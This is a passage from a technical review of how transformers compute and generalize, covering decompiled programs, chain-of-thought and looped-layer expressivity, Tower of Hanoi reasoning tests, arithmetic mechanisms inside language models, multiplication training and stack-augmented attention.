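The fourth program checks **brackets nested up to four deep**, with a for an opening bracket and b for a closing one. At each step, the network must say which symbols may come next. Uniform attention computes the shares of a's, b's and the start marker. Since there is only one start marker, its share shows how much a single symbol counts at the current length. The MLP then applies three rules:

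- a may follow if share(a) − share(b) < 4 · share(start)
- b may follow if share(a) > share(b)
- the string may end if share(a) = share(b)

After aaaa, the shares are 4/5 for a, 0 for b and 1/5 for the start marker. The difference between the shares of a and b is 4/5, which equals the limit of 4 · 1/5, so another a is not allowed. After aab, the difference is 1/4 and the limit is 4/4, so either symbol may follow, but the string can't end yet. The networks for brackets nested up to two deep and up to twelve deep used more complicated versions of this method, with unequal weights for a and b.

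### What a failed decompilation means

Huang and colleagues tried many network sizes and training settings for each task and kept the network that generalized best. The table shows the results for these networks.

| | Generalized, decompiled | Generalized, not decompiled | Did not generalize, not decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 | 5 | 3 |

The three algorithmic tasks without a program were parity, addition, and copying strings with repeats. None of the networks that failed to generalize yielded a program, which Huang and colleagues take as evidence that such networks rely on tangled methods rather than short programs. The five formal languages in the middle column show why failing to recover a program isn't enough to establish this.

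The method failed on five networks that made no errors up to length 150, each time because of layer normalization. Layer normalization divides by a standard deviation that varies between inputs, but the translation has to replace it with a constant. If this changes the network's behaviour, the method fails even when the network's procedure is short. One of the five networks recognizes brackets nested up to three deep. The method succeeded at depths two, four and twelve, so this network probably counts brackets too. Another has to find the last symbol that isn't a 2, which no C-RASP program can do, so that failure fits the theory.

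Layer normalization does not explain every failure. When Huang and colleagues left it unchanged and pruned only connections between components, most of the networks that had failed still needed many of those connections.

Whether a network can be decompiled also depends on the range of input lengths tested. A network that fails on long inputs may behave erratically there, in ways a short program can't reproduce. Huang and colleagues therefore took six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 but failed on longer inputs, and required the program to match the network only up to length 50. This let them decompile three of the six. Some networks that don't generalize may therefore run a short program within their training range, although that program doesn't explain how they fail beyond it.

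The link between whether a network generalizes and whether it can be decompiled is also weaker across random seeds. On copying with unique pairs, all ten networks generalized but only seven could be decompiled. On a task that interleaves three majority problems, none of the ten generalized but two could be decompiled.

An operation missing from the list of simple operations makes a program harder to read, but does not count as a failure. The list covered 34% of the attention-score operations in the published programs, 30% of those that produce output scores, and 19% of the MLPs. People had to interpret the rest from plots. A program with few lines can therefore still be complex. The sorting program has only five lines, but one of them contains a matrix with a row and a column for each of 150 numbers, or more than 22,000 entries.

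A successful decompilation doesn't prove that the program is the only correct description of the network. Sun and Toneva cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that several algorithms can fit the same circuit, and several circuits can fit the same algorithm. The agreement across random seeds and network sizes makes the program for finding the most frequent character more convincing than a single match would.

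The networks were also small, with at most four layers, and each learned only one task. They used GPT-2's learned position encodings, which most current language models do not use. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a short program, but the induction heads in such models suggest that some parts might.

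## Extra steps: written reasoning and repeated layers (from 2023)

Decompilation yielded no short program for parity or addition, and transformers usually fail at both on longer inputs. Both tasks become easier if the model can write intermediate results before its answer. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained language models to write these results into a "scratchpad", which greatly improved their performance on tasks ranging from long addition to running computer programs. Most researchers now call the intermediate tokens a chain of thought.

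Written tokens help in two ways. The model runs through all its layers again for each new token, and each pass can use the tokens written before it. A model with 12 layers that writes 100 tokens can therefore run up to 1,200 layers in sequence. The tokens also record earlier results, so the model can look them up instead of computing them again.

For parity, the model can write the running result after each bit, as in the tests by Faria and Candido Junior. For 1101, it writes "odd, even, even, odd", and the last result is the answer.

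### What the extra steps make expressible

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how the gain depends on the number of written tokens in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. The table gives the results they proved for an input of length n, along with the earlier bound for no written tokens.

| Written tokens | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC0 |
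| About log n | At most the problems that a machine can solve with memory proportional to log n |
| About n | All regular languages, including five-cup shuffles, but nothing beyond the context-sensitive languages |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly P, the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time |

For an input of 1,000 symbols, log n tokens is only about ten, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem that so few tokens would help solve. Other researchers have since calculated the minimum number of written tokens that various algorithmic problems require, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

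The central proof shows that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. This requires finding earlier entries by number, which is awkward because uniform attention computes shares instead of counts. A count of 3 appears as 3/10 at position 10 and as 3/20 at position 20. To remove this difference, the network forms the vector (c/i, 1/i, −c/i, −1/i) for a count c at position i. Layer normalization then rescales it to

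(c, 1, −c, −1) / √(2c² + 2)

which no longer depends on i. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 only if their counts are equal, so an attention head can find the matching entry.

The construction relies on hard attention, which selects the highest score however small its lead. For counts of 3 and 4, the dot product is 0.997. For 100 and 101, it is only about 0.000000005 below 1, so softmax attention would need enormous scores to separate them. The proof therefore shows that suitable weights exist in an idealized transformer, but it gives little reason to expect that training will find them.

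### Rewriting the whole tape

Several groups trained transformers on scratchpads and saw little improvement on longer inputs. Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, got better results with a format modelled on a Turing machine. Such a machine changes only one cell of its tape at a time, so each new state of the tape is nearly a copy of the last. A Turing Program writes out the whole tape at every step. For 2758 + 467, it looks like this:

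| Numbers still to add | Carry | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2758 + 467 | | |
| 275i + 46h | 1 | 5 |
| 27f + 4g | 1 | 25 |
| 2h + e | 1 | 225 |
| c + ^ | 0 | 3225 |

Letters replace the digits the model is adding at that step, from a for 0 to j for 9. The sign ^ means the number has no digits left.

Because the model mainly has to copy, Hou and colleagues chose Hard-ALiBi, a position encoding that suits copying. Some attention heads attend only to the last few tokens, while others attend to all tokens but get no position signal. Together they can find where the last few tokens occurred earlier and copy what came next, much as an induction head does with a single token.

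| Task | Longest training input | Test input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 50 digits | 100 digits | 98% |
| Multiplication by a one-digit number | 50 digits | 100 digits | 97% |
| Multiplication by a three-digit number | 50 digits | 100 digits | 97% |
| Fitting a line by gradient descent | 50 data points | 80 data points | 95% |

The last task allowed small rounding errors, while the others required an exact match. Results on longer additions varied considerably with the random seed.

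Hou and colleagues also trained transformers on ten randomly generated Turing machines, each with 5 states and 15 symbols. The transformers predicted the next tape almost perfectly on tapes two to three times longer than those in training. But the test covered only single steps. In a full run, the model would have to continue from its own output, so any mistake would affect later steps.

The format has two other weaknesses. Copying by matching recent tokens fails if the same run of tokens occurs twice, so the accompanying proof excludes machines and inputs that produce such repeats. The format also needs many tokens, roughly 15,000 to add two 100-digit numbers, because each of the 100 steps writes out everything that is left.

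### Addresses and logged changes

Kraus and colleagues proved that written steps can't make transformers generalize on every algorithmic task if the alphabet is fixed and the position encodings are standard. Under these conditions, the idealized learner from the work on C-RASP can generalize to arbitrary lengths only on problems in TC0, however many tokens it writes.

Like the argument about copying, the proof starts from the few counts and recent symbols that a C-RASP program keeps from the input. These determine everything the program writes afterwards, including its answer. Ten counts can take at most (n + 1)¹⁰ combinations of values on an input of length n. A threshold circuit can compute the counts and look up the answer in a table of all the combinations, without carrying out the written steps. This argument doesn't apply to the lookup in Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, which compares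 counts at different positions, something C-RASP can't do.

The result doesn't rule out success at, say, twice the training length. It also leaves room for parity, which is in TC0, but the format has to suit C-RASP. Running results don't, because the model has to find the next bit by its exact position. Kraus and colleagues' format starts with "even" and adds one more word for each 1 in the input, alternating between "odd" and "even". For 1101 this gives

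even, odd, even, odd

and for 0010100 it gives only "even, odd, even", while running results would take seven words. To know when to stop, the model compares the number of words written with the number of 1s. After training on strings of up to 30 bits, transformers using this format also handled 60 bits well, but those writing running results failed.

Problems outside TC0 need a larger change. Kraus and colleagues give each tape cell its own address token, which the model can look up like an index hint, and increase the number of addresses as the input grows.

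Addresses alone are not enough, because a machine may write to the same cell many times and the model needs the latest value. Finding the last occurrence is another thing that C-RASP can't do in general. The solution is to log changes instead of values. For each symbol s, the model then computes

balance(s) = starts as s (1 or 0) + changes to s − changes from s

Suppose a cell starts as 0 and the log for its address contains 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1. The balance of 1 is 0 + 2 − 1 = 1, and the balance of 0 is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the cell now holds a 1. The order of the entries doesn't matter, so counting replaces the search for the latest entry.

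With both devices, the idealized learner can generalize on anything a Turing machine can compute. For a machine with one tape, each step takes four tokens: the machine's state, the address, a separator and the change. That is far fewer than rewriting the tape would take. A real model has a finite vocabulary, but its context is also limited, so it needs only enough addresses to fill that context. Training can start the addresses at a random number so that the model also learns the high ones.

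Kraus and colleagues tested these ideas on six-layer transformers, again training on lengths up to 30 and testing up to 60. Addresses clearly helped the transformers evaluate nested logical formulas. When tracking five objects through swaps, transformers with addresses generalized to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding logged changes improved this further. In a variant with only two kinds of object, addresses helped by reducing copying errors, and logged changes helped by preventing most of the wrong updates, which were otherwise the main errors on long inputs.

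Models were still hard to train on the five-object task. Even with both devices and training lengths up to 50, only one seed generalized. The reported results are also from the best three seeds for each format, chosen partly by their accuracy on longer inputs.

The same devices helped three existing language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Numbers used as addresses generally improved their accuracy on formulas and swaps, especially on longer inputs. In another test, the models had to give the final values of variables in a short program without writing any steps. They did much better when comments in the program recorded each change, such as "1 -> 0".

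### Repeating layers without writing

A transformer can also gain steps without writing anything, by passing its vectors through the same layers several times. Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues introduced this design in 2018 as the Universal Transformer, and later versions are known as looped transformers. If B stands for the shared layers and e for the input vectors, a common version computes

h′ = B(h + e)

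in every loop. The number of loops can grow with the input while the number of weights stays the same.

A looped transformer updates all positions at once in each loop, whereas chain of thought adds one token at a time. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that looped transformers can match any deterministic chain of thought with the same number of iterations. When that number grows only logarithmically with input length, looped transformers can solve strictly more problems than chain of thought.

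Training often fails to achieve this. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) reports a test on prefix sums, the running totals of a sequence. Pairwise merging could compute these in about log n loops, but networks whose loop count grew at that rate failed at every length beyond the training range.

A common alternative is to use as many loops as the input has symbols. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, found that this makes results unreliable. During training, inputs of the same length always get the same number of loops, so the network only has to be right after exactly that many. It may reach the correct answer after some loop and then change it to a wrong one in the next.

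They compared this rule with always running 20 loops, running a random number of loops within 5 of the input length, and using a stopping rule that the network learns. They trained the networks on lengths below 20 and tested them on lengths from 20 to 60. The table shows the percentage of outputs that were entirely correct when each network used its own stopping rule.

| Task | 20 loops | Loops = length | Length ± 5 | Learned stopping |
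|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 17.8 | 14.3 | 29.6 | 39.2 |
| Brackets | 51.8 | 34.2 | 85.4 | 93.2 |
| Listing each symbol once | 24.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 77.5 |
| Copying | 33.0 | 43.8 | 54.4 | 41.3 |

Random and learned stopping also made separate training runs more alike. To measure this, Kuo and colleagues used the correct answers to pick the best number of loops for each example. On brackets, the standard deviation between runs was 33.3 percentage points when the number of loops equalled the length, and 3.6 with learned stopping. On copying, learned stopping made the runs similar but not accurate, so consistency alone doesn't mean the networks have learned a general procedure.

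Looped transformers can also fail when nesting is deeper than in training. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026), the models were trained on expressions nested one or two levels deep and given the correct depth at test time. With learned position encodings, accuracy on one task fell from 100% at two levels to 10% at three.

### What happens inside the loops

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) examined why looped transformers eventually fail. It tested two designs on questions that follow a chain of relations, such as who employs someone's mother. Both were trained on chains of at most 11 relations, with only the final answers given, but they learned procedures that also worked on somewhat longer chains.

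In the first design, the number of loops depended on the length of the chain. The network kept the current person or thing at the position where it would give its answer, and in each loop it attended to the next relation. When Liang and colleagues replaced the activation at that position with one from another example, the network applied the next relation in the original chain to the other example's person or thing. In the second design, training varied the number of loops independently of the chain's length, and the intermediate results moved along the sequence from one relation's position to the next.

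The first network must also track which relations it has already used. Liang and colleagues found a direction in its activations that marks a relation as unused. At the fourteenth relation, beyond the training range, they replaced the activation with the later one from after the relation had been used, and the network made the correct step only 9.4% of the time. Adding the direction back raised this to 93.8%, while adding a random direction of the same size had no effect.

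Both procedures became unreliable on much longer chains. With 30 input tokens, the first network made 5.5% of the correct steps at relations 12 to 19. Replacing the activation at the answer position with the one from a run on the first 20 tokens raised this to 83.6%. The network could therefore still apply the relations, but the longer input had damaged its record of the current entity.

The second network shows again why a successful probe isn't enough. After extra loops, the output layer could still read an intermediate entity correctly 96.9% of the time, but the network could hardly use it for the next step. The score for the correct next entity had dropped from 0.650 to 0.038. Neither design reliably corrected its mistakes. If each step fails with probability h and the network never recovers, the chance of K correct steps is

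(1 − h)ᴷ

and it falls even faster if h rises along the way.

Some networks gave correct answers on longer inputs without computing every intermediate state. In one task, each step multiplied a number by a given factor, added 1 and took the remainder after dividing by a fixed modulus. With a modulus of 10, multiplying by 5 and adding 1 turns both 2 and 4 into 1, so the network can get later steps right without having computed which of the two it had. Looped transformers generalized more often when the modulus allowed different numbers to merge in this way than when it was prime.

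### Long procedures in reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models trained to write long chains of thought. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle tests how long they can follow a simple procedure. It has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

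In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models to list all the moves that solve the Tower of Hanoi, and ran each puzzle size 25 times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost always right with five disks, which take 31 moves. The models began to fail at around eight disks, or 255 moves, and accuracy then dropped to nearly zero. Near that point, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left.

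The models failed at about the same size even when the prompt gave them the algorithm, so finding the method was not the main difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through about 100 moves with ten disks before its first error, but fewer than 50 with twelve, so the failures did not depend on the number of moves alone.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the tests did not separate reasoning from answer length. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows a full Tower of Hanoi solution for at most 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen acknowledged that the models failed well before this limit, and suggested that they cut their answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen also found that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the same study had no solution, a flaw that *Rethinking the Illusion of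 Thinking* (2025) also notes. This flaw undermines the scores on those puzzles but not on Tower of Hanoi.

Accumulated errors might also explain the failures, but not if the error rate per move was constant. At a constant rate, a model that completes 31 moves correctly 98% of the time should complete the 1,023 moves for ten disks with probability 0.98³³, or about 51%, but the observed accuracy was close to zero. Either errors became more frequent in longer puzzles or the models stopped following the procedure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* describes broken rules and repeated states in the original results, so shortened answers can't account for all the failures.

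Later tests distinguish these possibilities better. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the optimal strategy, allows no external tools, and requires them to write the state of the puzzle after every move. This shows whether a model chose the wrong move or updated the state incorrectly. In one condition, the model is given only the current state and makes a single move, so it doesn't have to process a long record. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the tests to nine puzzles and includes GPT-5 Pro. The scores in *The Illusion of Thinking* are for models from early 2025, so they don't establish the limits of newer ones.

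The results look very different when a computer carries out the moves. Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. In a small number of trials, accuracy was very high, and the answers took fewer than 5,000 tokens, although the solution has 32,767 moves. The models could state the procedure correctly, but they only had to describe the repeated step once, and the computer kept track of the disks.

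## How transformers do ordinary arithmetic (from 2024)

Language models can also do simple arithmetic without writing any steps. The method taught at school adds one column of digits at a time, from right to left, and carries a 1 whenever a column reaches 10. Many language models can't apply this method directly, because they receive a number such as 226 as a single token, not as separate digits, and have to produce the whole answer at once.

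### Neurons that respond to patterns

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four models trained on ordinary text: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models prompts such as "226 − 68 =", covering the four basic operations, and analysed only those the model answered correctly.

Activation patching showed which parts of the models matter. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where MLPs in the middle and later layers compute the answer. In Llama3-8B, the researchers kept these parts and replaced all other activations with averages. The reduced network retained 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. Six attention heads were enough for addition, but multiplication needed 20.

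Each MLP contains thousands of neurons, units that respond to certain inputs and raise or lower the scores of particular tokens. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for each operation, and many of them respond to a simple pattern. One neuron responds when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the result is a multiple of 8, or when the two numbers are equal.

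Several such patterns together can determine an answer. For 226 − 68, suppose one neuron raises the scores of results from 150 to 180, another raises those of results ending in 8, and a third raises those of results with a 5 in the tens place. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two patterns, and only 158 fits all three. In the model, each neuron changes the scores only slightly, and the model outputs the number with the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues call this method a "bag of heuristics".

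The researchers matched a neuron to a pattern if at least 60% of the prompts that activated it most strongly fitted the pattern. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% matched a pattern. That figure depends on a list of patterns they compiled by hand, so the ablation results are stronger evidence. Removing all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on prompts that fitted it by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other prompts. The model still answered many prompts correctly because neurons for other patterns supported the right answers.

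The method is not exact. Llama3-8B answered 97% of additions correctly with numbers up to 300, and 84% of multiplications. When it answered wrongly, enough neurons matched the problem, but they gave the correct number slightly less support. Nikankin and colleagues also found that the earliest version of Pythia that was good at arithmetic already used pattern neurons. In the small networks that learned modular addition, by contrast, a general method gradually replaced memorized answers.

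### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with the vectors that represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Part of each number's vector grows steadily with the number, and other parts repeat at regular intervals. They described the vector for a number a as

helix(a) = C · (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

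where C is a matrix fitted to the activations. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. This version has one line and four circles.

A model could add two numbers by adding their angles on each circle, as in the clock algorithm for modular addition. The table shows this for 36 + 59, with angles as fractions of a full turn.

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum, without full turns | What it says about the answer |
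|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | It is odd |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | Its last two digits are 95 |

No step carries a digit from one column to the next. The line still helps with larger sums because it separates numbers such as 20 and 120, which are at the same point on every circle.

To test whether the models use this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum, then replaced the new number's activation with the fitted helix for the original number. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.21 at the best layer, compared with 8.34 for the full original activation. Using the nine directions in which the activations varied most, the same number of components as the helix, raised it by 6.13, and using a polynomial raised it by 3.09. A helix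 fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

The models therefore use the helix when they add, but it does not contain all the information they hold about numbers. When GPT-J had to multiply by 1.5, the helix raised the score by 5.16, while the nine main directions raised it by 6.65.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the two helices to the final position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the MLPs build the new helix, but they suspect the MLPs use the same trigonometric identities as the clock algorithm. The evidence for a helix of the sum was weaker in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

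### One sum inside Claude

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer, and another determines its last digit.

To find these paths, the researchers approximated the model's MLPs with a network of features, units that each tend to respond to a recognizable pattern. On the first path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the second, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to one for sums ending in 5. The answer, 95, is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

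The second path uses a separate feature for the pair 6 and 9, as if looking it up in an addition table. A short argument shows why such a step is necessary. Suppose a unit receives a contribution u from the first number and v from the second, and responds when their total is positive. If it responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, then

u(1) + v(4) + u(2) + v(3) > 0

The same four terms also make up the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those totals must be positive too. The unit would then respond to a sum of 4 or 6 as well as 5. A network therefore can't detect "the sum is 5" in one such step, but it can first detect particular pairs and then combine the results.

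Interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, the size estimate stayed mostly intact and the model answered 98, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. But when they suppressed the features for a final 9, the model answered 91, even though 6 + 6 ends in 2.

The feature for 6 and 9 also helps when the text doesn't state the sum explicitly. In one citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, which means adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The model therefore has a reusable component for adding last digits, not just a memorized answer to 36 + 59.

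When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the method taught in school, in which 6 and 9 make 15 and the 1 carries over. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations but had to develop its own way of calculating. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence of what happens inside it. Anthropic also warns that the tracing captures only a fraction of the computation and that the tools may introduce artefacts.

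### One method or several?

These findings may be compatible. The pattern study and the helix study both include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference between models can't explain the different descriptions. A neuron that takes input from a circle of period 10 and responds only near one point on it will look like a detector for a particular last digit. With a longer period, it will look like a detector for a range of numbers. The helix may therefore be how numbers are represented when they reach the MLPs, and the pattern neurons may compute with them.

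The two paths in Claude also fit this picture. On a circle of period 100, neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so a small error gives a nearby number. On a circle of period 10, they are 36° apart, far enough to identify the last digit reliably. But some of Claude's features, such as those for numbers that start with a particular digit, do not correspond to regular waves.

The accounts differ on the middle step. If the MLPs multiply sines and cosines to build the helix for the sum, the clock describes the algorithm well. If many neurons each contribute a partial rule, a bag of heuristics could produce the same helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching shows that the models use this helix but not how they produce it, so the question remains open.

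None of the three studies found a carry that passes from digit to digit. This may be partly because of how numbers are split into tokens. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models with a separate token for each digit might work differently, and Kantamneni and Tegmark say that one such model, Gemma-2-9B, would need further steps. Barez and colleagues list studies of integer addition from 2024 and 2026, but these concern toy models. The most recent language model in the three studies, Claude 3.5 Haiku, dates from 2024, so larger current models may add differently.

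### Why ordinary training fails at multiplication

Multiplying long numbers requires much more information to come together at each digit. Number the digits of a and b from the right, starting at 0. The running total at position k is

tₖ = (sum of all aᵢ · bⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from position k − 1

Digit k of the answer is the remainder when tₖ is divided by 10, and the next carry is tₖ divided by 10, rounded down. For 12 × 34, the totals are 2·4 = 8, then 2·3 + 1·4 = 10, then 1·3 + 1 = 4, where the added 1 is the carry. The digits from right to left are 8, 0 and 4, so the answer is 408. With two four-digit numbers, the thousands digit depends on ten products of digits.

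Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers from scratch to multiply four-digit numbers, with all digits in reverse order. After ordinary training, a two-layer network with four heads per layer got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the complete answers. It quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the hundreds digit, but it never learned the other four. A 12-layer network did no better, although Bai and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters reached 95%.

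The same two-layer design reached 100% accuracy with a different training method. At first, the training examples included written steps, such as 48 + 360 for 12 × 34. With each pass through the data, the researchers removed eight more tokens from the start of these steps, until only the question and answer were left. Two layers are therefore enough to compute four-digit multiplication, and the difficulty is in learning it.

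Bai and colleagues found that this network uses the positions of earlier tokens as temporary storage. Each first-layer head attends to a pair of digits, one from each number, and stores information about the pair at the current position. When the network produces an answer digit, second-layer heads attend to the positions that hold the pairs needed for that digit. For the hundreds digit, these pairs include a₂ with b₀, a₁ with b₁, and a₀ with b₂.

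Each first-layer head outputs a weighted mix of the vectors for its two digits. This mix identifies the pair, but the network still has to compute the product from it. The digits lie partly on circles with periods of 10, 5 and 2, as in the helix. Waves with these periods, plus a constant, explained about 84% of the variation in the network's embeddings and 99% in its final layer. The same waves and constant would explain about 56% of the variation in ten random values, so the embedding result is less striking than it looks.

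Several observations support this account of the trained network. Changing one input digit affected the answer digits that depend on it, including the middle ones, but this did not happen properly in the ordinary network. Probes also predicted the running total much more accurately than they did in the ordinary network. But Bai and colleagues did not change the stored pairs, so the evidence that the network retrieves and uses them comes mainly from attention patterns.

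They did test whether the running total was what ordinary training lacked. They attached simple linear predictors to two second-layer heads and added the error in predicting tₖ to the training loss:

loss = error in the answer + λ · average squared error in tₖ

Here λ sets the weight of the second term. With this extra loss and no written steps, the two-layer network reached 99%. It developed a similar way of storing pairs, and one of its heads attended to all the required digits at once. The fix works only for multiplication, because the designer has to know which intermediate value will help. The study also did not test longer numbers.

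### Multiplication on a grid

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that these distant connections come from writing the numbers in a line, not from multiplication itself. Wei places every product of two binary digits on a grid. At each step, the products move diagonally towards the first column, where each cell keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the next cell. For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, the cells in the first column receive totals of 1, 2 and 1. After carrying, they hold 1, 0, 0, 1, which is 9 in binary.

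A network with 321 weights learned this rule from numbers of 2 to 6 bits. It updates each cell from its immediate neighbours and repeats the update as often as necessary. It also rounds the results to whole numbers, which removes small errors much as sharpening does in a neural Turing machine. It made no errors on the 50 pairs of 4,096-bit numbers tested. Small transformers and Mamba, a newer recurrent network, also learned the individual steps perfectly on the same grid, but failed on longer numbers when they had to repeat those steps.

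This shows that the steps of multiplication are easy to learn with a suitable layout, but the network did not have to discover those steps, because Wei supplied all the products and trained it on the correct next state of the grid. The neural GPU of 2015 had less help and still generalized from 20-bit numbers to 2,000-bit numbers in its best run. The result also doesn't refute Bai and colleagues' diagnosis for transformers that answer in one pass. Distant digits still affect each other on the grid, but their influence travels one cell at a time over 4,106 steps.

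### Values that are present but not passed on

A network may contain the intermediate values of a textbook formula without using them as the formula suggests. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained three 10-layer transformers from scratch to find one digit of a number N in another base B. If D is the position of the digit, counted from 0 on the right, the answer is

⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

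where the brackets mean rounding down and "mod" gives the remainder. For N = 100, B = 8 and D = 1, the calculation gives 100/8 = 12.5, then 12, then a remainder of 4. The middle digit of 100 in base 8, which is 144, is indeed 4.

The networks used numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. They answered 99.83% of questions correctly when the number and base had never appeared together in training. At the position where the network reads D, linear probes recovered Bᴰ almost perfectly and explained 96% of the variation in N / Bᴰ. This looks like good evidence that the network computes the formula step by step and passes the quotient to the output.

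Patching showed that the output positions get information about which digit to find from D's position, not the quotient that the probe recovered there. Darade and Thorat replaced what the output positions read from D's position with the corresponding activations from another question. When the other question differed only in N, or only in B, every answer stayed the same, although either difference would have changed the quotient. When only D differed, 99.84% of the answers changed to those of the other question.

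Part of the probes' success did not depend on training, because the same probes recovered the intermediate values fairly well from networks with random weights, in some cases nearly as well as from trained ones. A linear fit to the inputs N, B and D explained only 25% of the variation in Bᴰ and 50% in the quotient, so even an untrained transformer mixes its inputs in ways that make such values easier to recover.

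Darade and Thorat also searched for a small set of attention connections that could do the task, and found that about 20% of the candidates were enough for 93.4% accuracy. In this reduced network, information about N, B and D travelled mostly along separate routes and came together only at the output. The study did not determine how the output positions combine the three inputs, so the networks might still carry out the textbook formula there.

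## Memory added to transformers and to newer recurrent networks (from 2024)

The parallelizable neural Turing machine was one attempt to give a network a changeable memory without losing parallel training. Other researchers put stacks into transformers or looked for recurrent updates that run in parallel.

### A stack inside attention

*Stack Attention* (DuSell and Chiang, 2023) replaces attention in the middle layer of a five-layer transformer with a stack. The stack mixes the results of pushing, popping and doing nothing, as in Joulin and Mikolov's network, but its entries are vectors. The layer outputs the top entry.

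This stack works less well when the network has to guess. If a marker separates a string from its reverse, as in 01#10, the network can start popping at the marker, but without one, as in 0110, it has to guess where the middle is. DuSell and Chiang therefore built a second version that considers every possible sequence of pushes and pops and averages the resulting top entries. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the string's length, but a shortcut keeps the computation proportional to the cube of the length.

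They trained the networks to predict the symbols of strings from five context-free languages, using strings of length 40 to 80 for training and 40 to 100 for testing. The simple stack did better than ordinary attention on four of the languages. The second version did well on all five at the training lengths, but got worse on longer strings in the two languages that require no guessing. An LSTM with the same kind of stack generalized better to longer strings. The simple stack's weights for pushing and popping were easy to read and showed that it pushed before the marker and popped after it.

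In *A Transformer with Stack Attention*, Li, White and colleagues (2024) kept ordinary attention and added a stack to every layer. The stack stores the position of its top entry as attention weights. If the top entry came from position j, the entry below it was on top at step j − 1, so popping restores the weights from that step. For example, if a network pushes at steps 1, 2 and 3 and pops at step 4, the top moves from position 3 to position 2, because position 2 was on top at step 2.

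The training inputs had 1 to 40 symbols, and the test inputs had 41 to 100. The table shows average accuracy in percent, and the transformers in it fill in the whole answer at once.

| Task | Transformer | Transformer with stack | Recurrent network with stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 54.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Carrying out pushes and pops | 50.4 | 93.1 | 100.0 |
| Arithmetic modulo 5, with brackets | 30.1 | 34.3 | 91.0 |
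| Solving equations modulo 5 | 20.0 | 29.8 | 89.9 |

The stack helped with nesting but hardly at all with modular arithmetic. Li and colleagues suspect that their transformer can't learn to count in cycles even with a stack. The recurrent network can keep the running remainder in its state.

Both designs are slower than ordinary attention because the network needs the earlier stack contents to compute the next ones. In DuSell and Chiang's implementation, parallel running time grows linearly with the string's length for the simple stack, quadratically for the second version, and logarithmically for ordinary attention.

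### A stack between layers

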